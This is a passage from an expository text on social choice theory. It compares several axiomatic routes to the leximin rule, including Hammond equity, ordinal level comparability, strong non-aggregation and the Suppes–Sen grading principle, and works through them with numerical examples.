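Some characterisations do not fit under a single heading. As the discussion of generalised leximin showed, the Pigou–Dalton principle implies Hammond equity under ordinal level comparability. Strong Pareto, anonymity, the Pigou–Dalton principle and ordinal level comparability therefore characterise leximin without separability or completeness. The Pigou–Dalton principle is a mild equity axiom that utilitarians accept, but ordinal level comparability, the invariance axiom, would not lead to leximin without it.

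The equity axioms look very different from one another. In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers report a 1999 theorem by Tungodden whose equity axiom gives priority only to deprived people. People can count as deprived if, for example, they have less than half the average in either of the two states. Under Tungodden's axiom, if the lowest rank at which two sorted vectors differ belongs to a deprived person, the vector with more at that rank is at least as good. Together with strong Pareto and anonymity, the axiom implies leximin for everybody, deprived or not.

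To see how the priority spreads, compare (8, 12, 12) with (9, 10, 10). Nobody has less than half the average in either.

| Vector | Change from the previous vector | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 12, 12) | start | |
| (8.5, 100, 100) | everybody gains | strictly better, by strong Pareto |
| (8.8, 9, 9) | the first person, now far below half the average of 69.5, gains 0.3 | no worse, by Tungodden's axiom |
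| (9, 10, 10) | everybody gains | strictly better, by strong Pareto |

We can make anyone deprived, meaning below the average, by first making the people above them rich enough. D'Aspremont and Gevers note that the theorem fails if deprivation is defined by the median instead. This is because nobody in the upper half can fall below the median, however rich the people at the top become, so the axiom never applies to conflicts within the upper half.

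### Four ways to reach Hammond equity

Leximin satisfies Hammond equity, so any list of axioms that only leximin satisfies must imply Hammond equity. Strong Pareto, anonymity and Hammond equity together imply every property of leximin, including separability, both invariance axioms and completeness. Given strong Pareto and anonymity, the remaining axioms in each such list are therefore together equivalent to Hammond equity, and the lists differ only in which axioms they use to imply it.

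The joint theorem needs one more axiom before this applies to it, since utilitarianism satisfies all its current axioms. Sakamoto's proposal, that at least one Pigou–Dalton transfer be strictly better, is too weak, as we saw. It is enough to require that at least one *leaky* transfer be no worse, where a leaky transfer gives the worse-off person less than the better-off person loses and the two do not change places. Every weakly utilitarian rule ranks all leaky transfers as worse because the total falls, and leximax does so because the better-off person loses, which leaves only leximin.

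Hammond equity requires favouring the worse-off person, regardless of the amounts at stake or how well off the bystanders are. The other lists divide these three requirements among several assumptions.

| Demand | Levels only | Levels and gains | Non-aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the bystanders | separability | separability | strong non-aggregation |
| Ignore the amounts | ordinal level comparability | trading through a third person | replication invariance |
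| Favour the worse-off | minimal equity | one acceptable leaky transfer | strong non-aggregation |

The non-aggregation theorem does not list separability as an axiom, but strong non-aggregation applies whatever the welfare of the people who neither gain nor lose. The theorem fails without this feature. Minimal non-aggregation and weak Hammond equity apply only when the person who gains is the worst-off in society, and both allow a rule that breaks ties in the welfare of the worst-off by comparing sums.

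Hammond equity also implies strong non-aggregation, given strong Pareto. Suppose one person gains 1 and a thousand better-off people lose 0.5 each. We can split the gain into a thousand parts and pair each part with one person's loss, and each paired change is acceptable under Hammond equity. The converse is false, since the geometric Gini rule satisfies strong non-aggregation but ranks (1.1, 2) below (1, 9). Strong non-aggregation does imply Hammond equity once we add replication invariance, even though utilitarians accept replication invariance and it has no egalitarian content.

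For three or more people, the levels-only theorem follows from the joint one. Both rely on invariance, and ordinal level comparability is a stronger requirement than cardinal full comparability. D'Aspremont and Gevers derive the levels-only theorem this way in their survey. The derivation doesn't work for two people, because the joint theorem fails there. They also point out that replacing cardinal full comparability with unit comparability, which allows comparisons of gains but not levels, eliminates leximin and leximax and leaves the weakly utilitarian rules. The joint theorem is therefore the common source of both 1977 results.

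### The same choice by each route

Leximin ranks (2, 4, 4) above (1, 9, 9), even though their totals are 10 and 19. The axioms in each theorem imply this ranking, but a utilitarian will object to a different axiom each time.

The equity-based proof applies Hammond equity twice, once for each person who loses, and then applies strong Pareto. Hammond equity is the only one of the theorem's axioms that a utilitarian rejects.

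If only utility levels count, the decisive axiom is ordinal level comparability, which requires the ranking of two distributions to stay the same when one increasing function is applied to everyone's utility. Such a function can turn 2 into 7 and 4 into 8 while leaving 1 and 9 unchanged, so (2, 4, 4) must compare with (1, 9, 9) as (7, 8, 8) does. Utilitarians agree with leximin that (7, 8, 8) is better than (1, 9, 9), since its total is 23 rather than 19. The axiom then requires (2, 4, 4) to be ranked above (1, 9, 9) too. Utilitarians accept separability and minimal equity but reject this axiom, because (2, 4, 4) has a total of only 10.

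When gains count too, the axioms of the joint theorem do not determine whether (2, 4, 4) is better than (1, 9, 9). Leximin prefers (2, 4, 4), while leximax and every weakly utilitarian rule prefer (1, 9, 9). The extra axiom settles the choice in favour of leximin, for instance by allowing a move from (0, 4) to (1, 2). It is also the only axiom a utilitarian rejects.

For the non-aggregation route, suppose that a gain of 0.5 to one person justifies a loss of 0.01 to each better-off person. Make 510 copies of (1, 9, 9) and let each of the 510 poor people gain 0.5 in turn, with every rich person losing 0.01 each time. The poor end at 1.5 and the rich at 3.9, so (1.5, 3.9, 3.9) is no worse than (1, 9, 9). By strong Pareto, (2, 4, 4) is better than (1.5, 3.9, 3.9), and therefore better than (1, 9, 9). The argument uses replication invariance to move from the small society to the large one and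 back, which a utilitarian accepts. A utilitarian would instead object to the first step, which strong non-aggregation permits even though it takes 10.2 units from 1,020 people to give one person half a unit.

### Does the ranking have to be complete?

The *Suppes–Sen grading principle*, named after Sen and the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who proposed it in 1966, is a quasi-ordering that uses only levels. It places one vector above another only if, once both are sorted, the first is at least as high at every rank and higher at some. It ranks (9, 3, 5) above (2, 5, 9), since the sorted lists are (3, 5, 9) and (2, 5, 9), but it does not rank (2, 4, 4) against (1, 9, 9).

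Strong Pareto and anonymity together imply every ranking given by the grading principle. d'Aspremont shows that the principle also implies both axioms, even if we apply it only to vectors that differ for at most two people. All four theorems therefore start from the grading principle and need their other axioms to rank the pairs it leaves unranked.

There are many such pairs. If we draw everybody's welfare in two states independently from the same range, the principle ranks the two states with probability 2/(n + 1) for n people, which is one half for three people and 2 per cent for 99.

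We can restate the principle so that its other properties are easy to check. One vector is at least as good as another if, for every level of welfare, the first has at least as many people at or above that level.

- Separability: a bystander adds the same to the count for both vectors, so changing the bystander's welfare in both makes no difference.
- Ordinal level comparability: applying one increasing function to everybody changes the names of the levels but not how many people are at or above each.
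- Cardinal full comparability: this follows from ordinal level comparability.

The principle requires comparing levels between people. With Ann's level written first, it ranks (5, 2) above (1, 4), because the sorted vectors are (2, 5) and (1, 4). If we lower Ann's scale alone by 4, the vectors become (1, 2) and (−3, 4), which the principle does not rank.

Neither theorem would hold without completeness. The grading principle satisfies every other axiom of the joint theorem, but it is not leximin, leximax or a weakly utilitarian rule. It also satisfies every other condition on the 1977 list, where minimal equity requires only that the rule is not leximax.

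The 1977 proof uses completeness in its last step. By then, the rule must treat all conflicts in which the better-off person stays ahead in the same way, and it cannot rank them as ties. Completeness therefore requires it to favour the worse-off person in all of them or the better-off person in all of them. Without completeness, the rule could leave them all unranked, as the grading principle does.

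Hammond's and Sakamoto's theorems have no such gap, because their axioms settle some conflicts directly, and those rankings determine all the others. Strong Pareto is necessary for this. Gravel, Magdalou and Moyes (2017), in *Hammond’s Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities*, propose a quasi-ordering that ranks distributions only where leximin and antileximax agree. It satisfies Hammond equity and anonymity but leaves some pairs unranked.

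### One verdict can replace completeness

The theorems based on invariance do not need to assume completeness either, if they include one positive verdict in favour of a worse-off person. D'Aspremont's 1985 version of minimal equity, which the grading principle violates, provides one for the levels-only theorem. Extending this verdict to every other conflict of the same kind does not require a complete ranking, and it gives Hammond equity. Completeness then follows from Hammond's theorem.

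The same is true of the joint theorem once we add an acceptable leaky transfer, though the argument is less obvious. Suppose that (1, 2) is no worse than (0, 4). By cardinal full comparability, anonymity and separability, it is then never worse for the worse-off of two people to gain a quarter of the gap between them while the other loses half of it. Let Ann, Bob and Carol start at (0, 16, 40).

1. Ann gains 4 and Bob loses 8, which gives (4, 8, 40).
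2. Bob gains 8 and Carol loses 16, which gives (4, 16, 24).
3. Bob is back at 16, so by separability we can ignore him. Ann may therefore gain 4 at a cost of 16 to Carol.

The acceptable loss has grown from two to four times the gain. Repeating the procedure with the new transfer raises it to 16 times, then 256 times, and so on without limit.

Repeating any one of these transfers between the same two people brings them towards a common level. That level is a third of the way up from the worse-off person's starting point to the better-off person's at a rate of two to one, and 1/257 of the way up at 256 to one. In any change that Hammond equity covers, both people end above where the worse-off person started, so a high enough rate puts the common level below both final levels. By strong Pareto, the change is then an improvement.

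Completeness matters to the theorems based on invariance only when they exclude leximin's rivals by name and don't require any verdict in favour of the worse-off. Someone who accepts the other levels-only axioms can leave unranked every conflict between a worse-off person and a better-off person who stays ahead. But if they side with the worse-off person in even one such conflict, they are committed to leximin for every pair of vectors.

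### Leximin without a shortage of information

Rawls saw the difference principle's modest need for information as an advantage. As d'Aspremont recounts, we need only identify the least favoured person and find out what that person would rationally prefer. This might suggest that leximin is the rule we are left with when we know too little to weigh gains against losses.

Sakamoto's theorem is strong evidence against this reading. Strong non-aggregation requires that, for every gain, there is a smaller loss that is acceptable at every level of welfare. To apply it, we must be able to tell whether a loss to someone at 9 is as large as a loss to someone at 90, which we can't do if we know only the order of welfare levels. Sakamoto therefore assumes that gains and losses are comparable between people.

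Yet the resulting rule ignores the size of gains and losses. If the two rich people in (1, 9, 9) had nine million each, (2, 4, 4) would still be better, though with the same permitted loss of 0.01 the proof would need about 900 million copies instead of 510.

Hammond's theorem holds even for a planner with perfect information about every gain and loss, so its case for leximin does not depend on a shortage of information. Such a shortage would not be enough to justify leximin either, because the grading principle and leximax need no more information than leximin does.

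D'Aspremont's "disturbing conclusion" that invariance axioms alone can explain the difference between leximin and utilitarianism is therefore true only for particular lists of axioms. Strong non-aggregation is the only axiom that separates the two rules on the non-aggregation list, and Hammond equity is the only one that does so on Hammond's list. Both are moral claims about what one person may lose so that another can gain.

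The choice of axioms also determines which discoveries should make a planner reconsider leximin. Suppose a planner adopts leximin because nobody can measure how much people gain or lose, and someone then finds a reliable way to do so. The planner no longer has that reason to assume ordinal level comparability, and so loses the argument for ranking (2, 4, 4) above (1, 9, 9). A planner who relied on strong non-aggregation and replication invariance would have no reason to reconsider, having already assumed that gains and losses could be measured.
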